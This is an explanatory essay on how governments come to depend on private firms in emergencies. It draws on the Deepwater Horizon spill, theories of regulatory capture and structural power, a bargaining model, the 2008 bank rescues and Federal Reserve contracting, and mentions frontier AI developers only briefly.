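# Government dependence on private firms in emergencies, from the 2008 rescue to frontier AI

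## What depending on a governed firm means

Governments regulate banks, oil companies, drug makers and technology firms, and often need their help in an emergency. A government depends on a firm when, in an emergency, it needs something from that firm that it cannot get elsewhere in time. This problem came up in the 2008 rescue of the US financial system, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the COVID-19 pandemic, and it has now come up again with the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

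The oil spill is the plainest case. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP, killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the broken pipe 5,000 feet below the surface, where only remotely operated vehicles could work. Under the Clean Water Act, in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* (2009), the President "shall direct all Federal, State, and private actions" against a spill that substantially threatens public health or welfare, and may set aside the usual rules on government contracts and hiring to get the oil removed. But the government owned nothing that could close the well. On 24 May reporters at the White House asked Admiral Thad Allen, the Coast Guard officer in charge of the federal response, whether the government could push BP aside. In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press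 Secretary Robert Gibbs, Admiral Thad Allen* (2010), he answered that this would raise the question "to replace them with what?"

### Legal authority and practical ability

Allen was separating the legal authority to give a binding order from the practical ability to do the work. He had the authority, since a federal commander could issue an order with the force of law if BP refused to act. PBS quoted a top BP official as saying that a takeover was "clearly within the government's power". But *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that senior Interior Department officials asked two employees of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the agency that then regulated offshore drilling, what they would do if the government took over. Both said they would hire one of the major oil companies.

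Government authority works best for stopping a firm from doing something. At the same briefing, a reporter asked what would happen if BP refused to give up a dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, that the Environmental Protection Agency thought too toxic. Carol Browner, the President's adviser on energy and climate, said there was a way to stop the company. But officials were still trying to find out whether any alternative was available, and how soon. Much of ordinary regulation works by stopping firms, as when an agency withholds a permit and the firm waits. In an emergency the government needs a firm to act, and an order cannot make the firm more capable. Allen issued 17 directives to BP. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), he acknowledged that BP and its contractors carried out, without direct government supervision, many of the actions he and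 other commanders ordered.

### What the firm holds

One reason governments need firms is expertise, the knowledge it takes to understand a problem and judge the proposed remedies. Bob Graham, the former senator who co-chaired the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said the Interior Department lacked in-house expertise and called the regulators "consistently outmatched" (KUNC 2011). An employee of the Minerals Management Service told the commission's staff that BP and the wider industry had ten times the expertise the agency could bring. In the 2008 rescue, the government was short of financial knowledge, such as what a bundle of bad mortgages was worth.

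Capacity is the people, equipment, supplies and legal access needed to carry out a remedy. BP had a great deal of it. One contractor recalled that when a team could not jump the queue at a machine shop, BP bought the shop. A government can close the gap in expertise and still lack capacity. By July the scientists whom the Energy Secretary had brought in could challenge BP's plans in detail, but the government still relied on BP and its contractors for the work on the sea floor.

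A firm may also control the place or the system where the trouble is. According to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* (2013), the hub of the effort to stop the leak was a room in a BP building in Houston, where screens showed about 20 ships, rigs and underwater vehicles and live pictures of the gusher. Officials worked there. An AI emergency could be an extreme case of this, since the developer alone may hold the model weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model.

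A government may understand its problem well and still depend on firms for a scarce product. Health ministries in 2020 knew that they wanted vaccines, but only a few companies could make them, and those companies had other customers. The last form of dependence is on the firms a government uses to reach the public. A health agency can write its own message, but a social media company decides how many of its users see it.

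Real cases mix these forms, and control of a site nearly always brings knowledge with it. The forms are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a ministry could hire many virologists and still have no way to manufacture a vaccine.

### What one side knows

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party in a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, as the seller of a used car usually does. The better-informed party can shape the other's decisions without lying or having any formal say in them, because it supplies the information the other uses to decide.

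In the first weeks of the spill, officials relied on BP for data, plans and estimates of success. BP gave them data when they asked but seldom volunteered any, so they had to know what to ask for. MMS staff checked each operation BP proposed for hazards and compliance with the rules, but they did not suggest alternatives or judge whether a plan was likely to work. Before BP lowered a steel dome over the leak in early May, it told the Interior Department's leaders that the probability of success was "Medium/High". Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, later said that the company's engineers had put the chance at 50 percent at best, which is arguably medium. But experts told the commission's staff that people in the industry widely expected the dome to clog with ice-like hydrates, which it did. An agency with its own well engineers might have learned of that expectation beforehand.

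Some of what looks in hindsight like an information asymmetry was ignorance on both sides. Until 27 May the government's official estimate of the flow was 5,000 barrels a day. It later put the early May flow at about 60,000. Suttles said that nobody at BP had then believed the flow was above 14,000. If that is right, BP knew more than the government but was still badly wrong, and even with full access to its files the government would have had to measure the flow to get the true number.

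### Regulatory capture

A firm that shapes its regulator's decisions may be accused of regulatory capture, meaning that regulation has come to serve the industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, industries want to use the state's power to coerce, which private parties lack, to obtain subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products and fixed prices.

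One of Stigler's examples was trucking. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where rail hauls were longer and trucks therefore threatened the railroads less. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A critic in ProMarket thinks his words "as a rule" claim too much.

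Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. For them capture means regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it ought to do three things:

- offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
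- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

On this view, an industry's gain from a rule is little proof of capture. Almost any rule makes somebody richer, so a scholar who infers a law's purpose from who benefits, as Stigler recommended, will almost always find apparent capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, while under strong capture the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it.

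A formal model shows what is at stake in the demand for proof of intent. Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013), in *Corporations and Regulators*, start from the fact that regulators need information about the market, and so must talk to companies, which gives the two sides a chance to strike a bargain. Let B be the company's gain from a favourable decision, C the cost of that decision to the regulator (chiefly the risk of exposure and punishment), t the payment or favour on offer, and Δ the degree of influence, meaning how far the regulator lets the company raise the probability of a favourable decision. Both sides profit when

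ΔB > t > ΔC

If, for example, B is $100 million, C is $1 million and Δ is 0.1, any favour worth between $100,000 and $10 million leaves both the company and the regulator better off. Since companies often stand to gain billions and regulators rarely stand to lose more than millions, Albino and his co-authors expect capture to be widespread. They infer this from motive, which Carpenter and Moss do not accept as evidence of capture in a particular case.

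The inequality also helps to show why dependence is not itself capture. A government that depends on a firm may defer to it even when t is zero, so nobody has to offer anything, and the official may want only what the public wants. The need also runs in the opposite direction. Stigler's industries wanted something from the state, but in the Gulf the state wanted something from an industry, because the state's special resource, coercion, could not close a well. After the spill the columnist Gerald O'Driscoll called the MMS "a striking example of regulatory capture". That may fairly describe the agency's record before April 2010, though Carpenter and Moss regard such charges as plausible but unproved. It poorly describes the weeks after the blowout, when the agency's staff deferred to BP largely because they thought BP knew better.

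Reiss (2014) points out that closeness to industry can also improve an agency's information and raise compliance, and that an adversarial relationship has drawbacks of its own.

Dependence and capture can still reinforce each other. If companies lobby to keep an agency small and its staff badly paid, the agency will know less when an emergency comes. Its dependence then results partly from what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of seeking regulation that benefits it. Officials who rely on an industry for years may also adopt its outlook without any bribe or promised job, which is known as cultural capture. A firm can also have influence simply because the government needs its activity, whether or not it lobbies, which political scientists call structural power.

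### What an emergency changes

Most regulators depend on firms for information every day. This is usually manageable, because an agency that doubts a company's figures can ask for more information and delay its application. The delay costs the company money and does the agency little harm. In an emergency the harm is already under way, so delay hurts the public, and a regulator who says no needs to propose something better.

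Emergencies also remove the procedures that normally require a firm to explain its decisions. MMS officials thought the first attempts to close the well did not need government approval, partly because the emergency was ongoing and partly because they knew the techniques. Speed is a good reason to waive a review, but the government then relies more on the firm's judgement.

Fear of an irreversible mistake can also make a government defer to a firm. In late May BP pumped heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down, but the attempt failed. BP's engineers concluded that safety disks in the well's steel lining had probably given way. If so, closing the well at the top might drive oil out sideways and up through the sea floor, where containing it would be nearly impossible. Government scientists doubted BP's account of where the mud had gone, but they could not rule out its theory. Because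 the possible damage was so great, that was enough to turn the response from closing the well to collecting the oil. Several of the scientists later said the attempt more likely failed because of the flow, which was many times stronger than the official estimate.

### Four questions to ask of each case

A government's dependence on a firm varies a good deal from one emergency to the next. Cases differ in what the government lacked, how long a substitute would have taken, what the firm wanted, and who checked the firm's claims.

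At Macondo, the government lacked both expertise and capacity. The MMS had at most four or five people in Houston to oversee BP's work. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings on the daily schedule.

The government's alternatives were slow. The only method experts regarded as reliable was a relief well, a second well drilled to meet the first underground, which BP expected to take about 100 days. BP was also drilling that well, so even the government's fallback depended on the company. Government expertise came sooner. Scientists began substantive reviews of BP's plans around the end of May, and on 19 June, about eight weeks after the oil began flowing, a Coast Guard admiral ordered BP to submit its containment decisions for review.

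BP shared the government's main goal of stopping the leak. Their interests differed over the size of the spill, since a company that must pay for the damage has reason to prefer a low figure. BP published no flow estimate of its own and suggested that the government's total of 4.9 million barrels was 20 to 50 percent too high.

At first hardly anyone checked BP's work. Later, three national laboratories, a group of outside scientists and BP's competitors did. In July, when BP was ready to shut a new cap on the well and test whether it would hold, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen delayed the test for a day while other experts looked into them. But BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed. One industry participant said that he rarely saw data that was not already public, and that worries about legal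 liability may have made people cautious. Checking also took time, and Paul Tooms, BP's vice-president of engineering, complained that the government's scientists had slowed the work down.

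## Why being needed gives firms bargaining power

BP kept control of the work on the Macondo well mainly because nobody else could do it. It did not have to lobby for that control. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about the sources and limits of this kind of power.

### Structural and instrumental power

The argument began with ordinary economic policy. Governments need growth and jobs, but in a market economy private firms decide how much to invest and whom to hire. If a new tax makes investment look less profitable, firms each decide on their own to invest less, and voters blame the government for the slump. Charles Lindblom, in *Politics and Markets* (1977), wrote of the "privileged position of business". Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, also quote his phrase for the penalty that follows an unwelcome policy, an "automatic punishing recoil".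 Officials expect this penalty, so they tend to drop the policy before anyone complains.

Fred Block made a similar argument in a 1977 essay that Jacobin reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (2020). In his account, "state managers", the people who run the government, rely on business confidence to produce growth, so capitalists need not mobilise to block radical reform. He added that exceptional circumstances can loosen this constraint. An emergency may do so, because a government fighting a war or a pandemic may worry less about investor confidence. But an emergency can also make the government depend heavily on a few firms, such as a particular shipyard or drug company.

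The influence firms have because they are needed is structural power. Instrumental power comes from what firms do in politics, such as lobbying, giving to campaigns and hiring former officials. Each can strengthen the other. Woll (2016) points out in *Politics in the Interest of Capital* that lobbying can help an industry grow until its departure would be a serious loss, and that politicians give easier access to firms at the centre of the economy.

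The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson doubted that structural power explains much about the details of policy. They wrote that the prospect of lost investment may put a subject on the agenda or rule out some options, but it "cannot tell governments what to do". In their view, the content of a particular law depends on instrumental power.

Culpepper and Reinke reply that a firm can also use its structural power on purpose, by refusing a deal. The credibility of the refusal depends on the firm's outside option, meaning what it gets without a deal. They compare business to a poker player whose structural power is the hand of cards and whose instrumental power is everything else, including the other players' hope that the winner may one day offer them a job. A player with a very strong hand does not need a good poker face, but still has to put the cards on the table.

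### A formula for the price of help

Suppose that a government needs a firm's help, and that its only alternative is a slower remedy. A simple bargaining model gives the payment P:

P = k + s(LD − k)

If each day without the remedy does L dollars of harm, and the next-best remedy would arrive D days after the firm's, the government loses LD by turning the firm down, so LD is the most it should pay. The least the firm should accept is k, its cost of helping plus what it gives up elsewhere, such as sales to other customers. Any price between k and LD leaves both sides better off than no deal, so they have a gain of LD − k to divide. The firm's share of that gain is s, a number between 0 and 1. If LD is smaller than k, the government should wait for the slower remedy.

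In a hypothetical example, a disaster does $1 billion of harm a day (L), the next-best remedy would arrive 30 days after the firm's (D), helping costs the firm $2 billion (k), and the two sides split the gain from a deal equally (s = 0.5). Waiting would cost the government $30 billion, so the gain is $28 billion. The firm recovers its $2 billion and gets half the gain, $14 billion, so the price (P) is $16 billion.

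Now suppose a second supplier could deliver 5 days after the first. Waiting for it would cost $5 billion, so the gain from dealing with the first firm falls to $3 billion and P falls to $3.5 billion. The government saves $12.5 billion even if it never buys from the second supplier. If the chance of such an emergency were one in ten, the expected saving would be $1.25 billion, so it would be worth paying roughly that much in advance to have the second supplier ready.

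A firm that the government needs can bargain for legal immunity, lighter regulation or control over how the work proceeds instead of money. BP received no fee for capping its own well, but for weeks it made most of the technical decisions.

The formula leaves out the price of the substitute, which is seldom free. If the second supplier would charge $4 billion, turning down the first firm costs the government $9 billion instead of $5 billion, and P rises to $5.5 billion. An expensive backup is still worth having, but it lowers P by less than a free one would.

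The formula also leaves out the emergency's effect on the firm. If refusing would cost the firm $20 billion because the disaster would continue, k in the first example falls from $2 billion to minus $18 billion, and P drops to $6 billion. A firm outside the disaster area with other buyers waiting is in a much stronger position, as vaccine makers were in 2020.

The government may also be able to use its legal powers to order the firm to help at a set price, or to threaten a penalty for refusing. A threatened penalty works like a cut in k, because it makes refusal less attractive. In the first example, a credible $1 billion penalty would lower P by $0.5 billion, far less than the government saves by having a second supplier.

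A company that could charge $16 billion in a catastrophe also has a reason to settle for less. It will later face the same government as regulator, tax collector and customer, and charging that much may hurt its reputation with everyone else. But a government that pays generously may encourage other firms to expect the same.

The formula assumes that both sides know L and D, but the firm may be the government's best source on how long the alternatives would take. Officials who believe D is 30 when it is 5 will pay $16 billion instead of $3.5 billion.

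### Which banks could refuse in October 2008

The 2008 bank rescues are a good test of these ideas because several governments faced much the same problem within a few weeks and made different deals.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The US Treasury asked Congress for money to support the financial system, but the bill failed on 29 September. Share prices fell, which wore down some of the opposition, according to Calomiris and Khan (2015) in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*. On 3 October Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP, which authorized up to $700 billion. The banks also had lobbyists, but the fall in the market closely resembled Lindblom's recoil.

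On 13 October 2008 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and told them that the government would buy $125 billion of their preferred shares, which would pay a fixed dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a set price, so it would gain if the banks recovered. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, also guaranteed the banks' new debt for three years.

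All the banks wanted the guarantees, but the healthy ones did not want the capital. A government that owns shares may interfere in management, and taking its money makes a bank look weak. Jamie Dimon, head of JP Morgan, told the bank's board that the money was "asymmetrically bad for JP Morgan". But if only the weakest banks took capital, any bank that took it would publicly admit it was in trouble, and taxpayers would own shares only in the worst banks. The government therefore needed the healthy banks to take it too, and no other firms could take their place.

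Culpepper and Reinke compare how the American and British governments tried to get healthy banks to join their 2008 rescues. At the Washington meeting, the head of Wells Fargo asked the other bankers, "why am I in this room, talking about bailing you out?" Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson pointed to the regulators present and said that Wells Fargo would get a call the next day saying it was short of capital and would be unable to raise any privately. All nine banks took the money.

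The British government wanted HSBC in its scheme for the same reason, but HSBC refused. It said it would go to court if the government tried to force it to join. It sent the head of its UK business to meetings with the Chancellor, rather than its chairman or chief executive. A government adviser recalled that HSBC "made clear that we had no power".

The difference came from where the banks earned their money, not from their financial health. Between January 2007 and October 2008, HSBC lost 14 percent of its market value, JP Morgan 13 percent and Wells Fargo 7 percent, while other large banks in Britain and the United States lost close to half. HSBC made only about a fifth of its profits in Britain, and more in Hong Kong. Wells Fargo operated almost entirely in the United States, so an angry American regulator could hurt it for years.

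Weak banks could not refuse the government's rescue scheme as HSBC had. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) depended on the Bank of England for cash, and its chief executive reportedly compared the talks to a drive-by shooting. Barclays was in a position between those of HSBC and RBS. It relied a good deal on the British market, but after HSBC refused, it raised capital from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, which let it stay out of the scheme too. It still benefited from the government's debt guarantees.

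Culpepper and Reinke don't think HSBC refused British state capital simply because of its price. Britain asked for a 12 percent dividend, against 5 percent in the United States, but Barclays paid its private investors more than the British government was asking, and the warrants attached to the American capital made it expensive for a bank that recovered quickly.

They find the same pattern in France and Germany. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Josef Ackermann, publicly ruled out taking state money, and only the weakest German banks joined the scheme. In France, the healthy bank that objected was Crédit Mutuel, but it earned nearly all its income at home, and it joined. The taxpayer results below are estimates from 2013.

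| Country | Healthy bank that objected | Share of business at home | Did all major banks take state capital? | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo | about 100% | Yes | $8–10 billion gain |
| United States | JP Morgan | 75% | Yes | $8–10 billion gain |
| France | Crédit Mutuel | 94% | Yes | $1 billion gain |
| United Kingdom | HSBC | 22% | No | $14 billion loss |
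| Germany | Deutsche Bank | 27% | No | $55 billion loss |

The American and British bailouts are good evidence about which banks could refuse to join a rescue scheme, but weaker evidence about why taxpayers won or lost. Warrants in Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs, the healthy banks in the American scheme, brought in $3–4 billion, while the American and British results differ by over $20 billion. Most of the British loss came from RBS and from Lloyds, which had taken over the failing lender HBOS, and the government would have had to rescue those two even if HSBC had joined.

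Lobbying does not explain the pattern well. American banks had far more contact with top Treasury officials than British banks did, and Paulson had run Goldman Sachs, yet the healthy American banks got the worse deal. Benjamin Blau and others found that financial firms received about $500 of extra TARP support for every dollar they had spent on lobbying in the previous five years. But that is a correlation, and it concerns how much aid a firm got, not whether a healthy bank could refuse it.

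### What the banks gained and taxpayers paid

Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated how much the American plan was worth to the banks. According to *Paulson's Gift*, Chicago Booth's summary of their work, the economists compared market prices on 10 October, the last trading day before the announcement, with those on 14 October. Bonds trade too rarely to give reliable prices, so they used credit default swaps, which insure against a company's default. When this insurance gets cheaper, the bond is worth more. They used GE Capital, the largest financial firm outside the plan, to control for general market movements.

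"Paulson's Gift," a study of the 2008 bank rescue, estimates that the plan raised the value of all claims on ten banks by about $130 billion. It cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion, mostly because the shares and warrants the government bought for $125 billion were worth less than that. The paper attributes the net gain of $86 billion to $109 billion to stopping a run, in which lenders refuse to renew their loans because each fears that the others will refuse.

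Bondholders, who had not been at Paulson's meeting and had promised nothing, received $120.5 billion, nearly all of the gain. Shareholders as a group lost $2.8 billion. They gained about $8 billion at each of Citigroup and Goldman Sachs but lost $34 billion at JP Morgan, which fits Culpepper and Reinke's view that the plan burdened the healthy banks.

Three weeks before the 2008 rescue plan, the investor Warren Buffett bought into Goldman Sachs on much better terms than the government got, with a 10 percent dividend and warrants priced 8 percent below the market. On Buffett's terms, the government could have kept 30 to 40 percent of the value it created, at no cost to taxpayers. But Buffett had to persuade only one bank, which wanted the money, whereas the government wanted all of them to take part. That may have left it little room to ask for more.

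These estimates are fragile. In the first draft of *Paulson's Gift*, dated 3 November, Veronesi and Zingales (2008) put the banks' gain at $133 billion and the cost to taxpayers at $112–135 billion, and concluded that the plan had created no value. In the later version, the gain hardly changed, but the cost fell by about $90 billion.

Veronesi and Zingales estimated a cost where Culpepper and Reinke reported a profit because they measured different things. Veronesi and Zingales priced the deal when it was made, while the banks might still have failed. Culpepper and Reinke counted the money that came back after the banks had survived. A government can make a profit on an investment even if it charged too little for the risk.

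### When nobody can speak for the banks

Woll argues that in the bank rescues of 2008, taxpayers paid most where the banks were least organised, whereas the usual theory of lobbying predicts that an industry does best when it organises.

She describes the talks as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A collapse would have hurt both the government and the banks, so a rescue was certain, and the two sides were bargaining over who would pay for it. If the banks could not agree on a joint contribution, the government had to pay.

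Denmark and Ireland were both small, open economies coming out of a housing boom. In the autumn of 2008, Denmark promised its banks support worth 256 percent of its annual output, and Ireland promised 328 percent. After a crisis in the 1990s, Denmark had set up a public guarantee fund for depositors and investors, which became a private fund for failing banks in 2007. In 2008 the country's banks agreed to pay into it in return for a state promise to step in if it ran out. Irish bankers came to the government alone or in pairs, and nobody tried to organise a joint contribution. By 2011 Denmark had made a profit worth 0.3 percent of its output, while Ireland had lost about €36 billion, or 22.3 percent of its output.

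Woll also compares France and Germany. French banking consists of a few large banks run from Paris. Their leaders talked daily during the crisis and designed a joint lending scheme with the state. German banking is split into commercial, cooperative and savings banks, which felt little duty to rescue one another. The German government tried to organise a shared rescue, but that broke down, and it had to take over the failing banks itself.

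The German case fits both theories. Woll sees a failure to coordinate, while Culpepper and Reinke see a strong bank that chose not to take part, which seems closer to what Ackermann did. Ireland is harder for Culpepper and Reinke to explain. They say a failing bank has to take whatever the government offers, yet Ireland's failing banks cost the public more, relative to the size of the economy, than those of any other country discussed here. A government can dictate terms to a failing bank and still have to cover its losses.

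Schelkle (2015), reviewing Woll's *The Power of Inaction*, thinks that in a crisis governments have more to fear from the weakness of private firms than from their strength. She was not convinced that inaction was a source of power even in Ireland, where she blames the government's incompetence as well as the banks' greed. Woll herself mentions that the Irish banks deceived the government.

Schelkle also raises a problem with measuring power from results. Irish and Danish banks look about equally powerful if judged by the sums promised at the height of the crisis, but very different if judged by the final cost.

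### Power or belief

A more basic objection is that structural power may depend largely on what officials believe. If a minister drops a bank tax for fear that banks will leave, we can't easily know whether they would have left. The political scientist Stephen Bell has argued that such power depends on how politicians interpret the threat, and that it changes when their ideas change. Woll partly agrees, noting that the shock of Lehman's failure ended the US government's hope that market discipline would get it through the crisis.

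Culpepper and Reinke accept that when officials act on what they expect a firm to do, the firm's power leaves no trace except the policy. They argue that open refusals do leave a record of meetings, threats and answers. But even HSBC's refusal worked because British officials believed that they could not compel the bank, and nobody tested that belief in court or in Parliament.

Officials sometimes regulate despite firms' warnings. Banks have long opposed rules that make them hold more capital, arguing that they raise costs and reduce lending, but British regulators tightened the rules after the crisis. The regulators had become less impressed by the banks' warnings, the Bank of England had gained staff and independence, and voters had begun to follow banking. Large banks also threatened to leave when the United States, the European Union and Switzerland moved to control executive pay, but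 no exodus had happened when Culpepper and Reinke wrote.

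## Wall Street staff and contractors in the 2008 rescue

In September 2008 the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), the part of the central bank that deals with Wall Street, had days to decide what mortgage securities were worth and which firms to save. They did not have enough people who could do this, so they appointed former bankers and hired financial firms as contractors.

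### Former bankers in government

Paulson ran Goldman Sachs until he became Treasury Secretary in 2006. He put Neel Kashkari, another former Goldman banker, in charge of TARP, and other Goldman alumni advised him. When he took office, Paulson promised to stay out of matters involving Goldman. The New York Times reported in 2009 that he obtained a waiver from that promise on 17 September 2008, the day after the government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG). Paulson would have had trouble running the rescue if he could not discuss Goldman. But Goldman had bought a great deal of protection from AIG, so it stood to gain from decisions about AIG.

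The New York Fed had a similar problem with its own staff. Federal criminal law bars them from working on matters that directly affect their own investments unless they have a waiver. On 19 September, the bank's president granted one to a senior official with investments in AIG and General Electric, according to *Federal Reserve System* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The bank's ethics officer had argued that the official's work was critical and the AIG holding very small. Selling it might also have broken securities law, because the official now had inside information. GAO did not judge whether the waiver was right, but it warned that such cases could look bad even when the sums were small.

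Some of the New York Fed's directors also had ties to firms that borrowed from it. Banks elect some of the directors, but the directors did not decide which firms got emergency loans. GAO concluded in a separate report that these ties may not be actual conflicts of interest but can look like them.

### Hiring firms to value and manage assets

From 2008 to 2010, the Fed's regional banks, mainly the New York Fed, paid contractors $659.4 million under 103 contracts to help run their emergency programs. The ten largest contracts made up 74 percent of the money. The regional banks awarded almost two-thirds of the contracts without competition, and these accounted for 79 percent of the fees.

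More than three-quarters of the spending went to rescues of single firms. When the Fed lent to a whole market against ordinary collateral, it could often use its existing systems. But a loan to AIG required somebody to value subsidiaries and unusual securities, and GAO found that the Fed's regional banks lacked enough expertise to do this.

The asset manager BlackRock received $181.8 million, more than a quarter of the total. It managed the assets of Maiden Lane, Maiden Lane II and Maiden Lane III, three companies the New York Fed set up to buy troubled assets linked to the investment bank Bear Stearns and to AIG. BlackRock valued the assets, sold securities and negotiated with other firms. The New York Fed chose it for the two AIG companies without competition because it had already studied the same assets for AIG.

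Some firms shaped programs without a Fed contract. A group led by JP Morgan designed a program to support money market funds and presented it to the New York Fed. The group also decided that JP Morgan should set up the program and register participants, but no fund ever used it.

The defence of awarding the contracts without competition is that nobody else could have done the work in time, which is convincing for the first weeks. New York Fed officials said they did not understand until 12 September how much cash AIG needed, and they lent to it on the 16th. In October, when the Fed started buying companies' short-term debt, the New York Fed picked the bond manager PIMCO one day after announcing the program. PIMCO started work at once and signed its final contract three weeks later.

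The defence is weaker for what came afterwards. The New York Fed awarded its longest and most expensive contracts without competition. They lasted more than two years, and some could have run for ten. Federal agencies may generally use an urgent contract awarded without competition only until they can arrange one, and for no more than a year, but that rule does not bind the New York Fed. When it held a competition for managers to buy mortgage securities, it finished in as little as four weeks and hired four firms on identical terms. Contracts of a few months, followed by a competition, would probably have met the emergency just as well.

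In March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted bond markets, the New York Fed hired BlackRock again, initially without competitive bidding, as before. BlackRock bought corporate bonds and commercial mortgage securities for the Fed. It also bought shares in bond funds, including its own, and agreed to give up its fees on those. A firm with experience in one emergency is the natural choice for the next. GAO had already found that, within the 2008 programs, the New York Fed was more likely to give new work to firms it was already using.

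### Rules for contractors' conflicts of interest

BlackRock and PIMCO managed similar assets for the New York Fed and for private clients. An employee who knew what the Fed was about to buy or sell could have used that knowledge to help the firm's other clients. The New York Fed therefore wrote safeguards into its contracts. Depending on the work, a firm might have to put its Fed team on a separate floor, limit who saw confidential information, monitor staff emails and restrict personal trading.

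GAO did not find any case in which a conflict had undermined a program's goals. But the New York Fed often relied on contractors' existing policies to manage conflicts and asked few of them for a written plan. In December 2008 it asked 13 contractors to disclose any conflicts, and only five replied in writing. One of the five, which held securities for several programs, said it knew of none. An affiliate of that contractor then borrowed from one of the programs, and the New York Fed's ethics officer learned of the loan two years later from a public list of borrowers.

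The bank did not have enough staff to inspect its contractors, so in 2009 it hired another contractor, the accounting firm KPMG, to help. Some of those inspections took place 12 to 14 months into a contract. The Treasury moved faster, issuing rules for its TARP contractors in January 2009, a month after GAO recommended a proper system for managing conflicts of interest. The rules required contractors to submit a detailed plan for handling conflicts, certify that the plan was accurate and report new conflicts as they arose.

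### Cultural capture

Rules about shares and trading cannot change how officials see the financial industry. The law professor James Kwak thinks officials' outlook helps explain why regulators were so lenient before the crisis. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) begins with a difficulty in calling that leniency capture. Regulators had plausible reasons to think freer markets would make credit cheaper, and a bad result does not prove that a decision was bad at the time. So Kwak asks why officials found the industry's arguments more convincing than the opposing ones.

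His answer is cultural capture, and he describes three ways in which it can happen.

The first is group identity. People tend to trust members of their own group more than others. In one study, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. People often move between regulating banks and lobbying for them. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. A regulator may therefore see a banker as a colleague and a consumer advocate as an outsider.

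The second is status. In one experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game, even though the labels were effectively random. Bankers before 2008 were rich and admired, and famous economists supported many of their ideas. Kwak thinks this prestige mattered most on technical questions, such as how much capital a bank needs against a complicated security, where an official who could not follow the mathematics had to decide whom to believe.

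The third is relationships. People care what their acquaintances think of them, especially if they will meet again. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when a productive colleague could see them, but only if the two often shared shifts. Banks can visit an agency month after month, which most consumer groups cannot afford. Early in 2011 the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, said that probably more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

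Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because officials always have other reasons for what they believe and researchers cannot run controlled experiments on regulation. The laboratory studies show that these influences exist, but they do not measure how strong they are when a trained official has months to study a rule. Kwak also notes that the influences are permanent features of human life, so on their own they cannot explain why deregulation sped up when it did. He suggests that finance was becoming more complicated and better paid, which made officials rely more on people they trusted.

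Kwak later gave an example from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). He quotes an email in which the official who led its team on complex mortgage securities described defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". A lawyer on the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs had wanted to pursue senior executives, but his superiors disagreed. Kwak says he cannot judge whether the SEC could have won that broader case, so the email is evidence of sympathy but does not prove that sympathy determined the SEC's decision.

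In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine how it supervised banks. According to ProMarket, Beim reported that a number of people at the Fed thought supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks" and were therefore slow to look for problems or follow them up.

### Paying AIG's counterparties in full

The New York Fed's most disputed decision in the crisis, which concerned AIG, can be used to test the idea. AIG had sold banks credit default swaps that insured the value of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from bundles of mortgages and other debts. When the CDOs lost value, or when rating agencies downgraded AIG, the company had to give the banks cash as collateral, and these payments were using up its cash.

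In November 2008 the New York Fed used Maiden Lane III to buy the CDOs, and the banks agreed to cancel the swaps. The Baseline Scenario's *The AIG-Maiden Lane III Controversy* (2009) gives the figures. The banks had protection on CDOs with a face value of $62.1 billion, some of which they did not own. The CDOs were worth $29.6 billion, and the banks already held $35.0 billion of AIG's cash, $2.5 billion more than the CDOs had lost. AIG got the excess back, and the banks ended up with the full $62.1 billion. According to GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011), about 76 percent of that money came from New York Fed loans, either to Maiden Lane III or to AIG.

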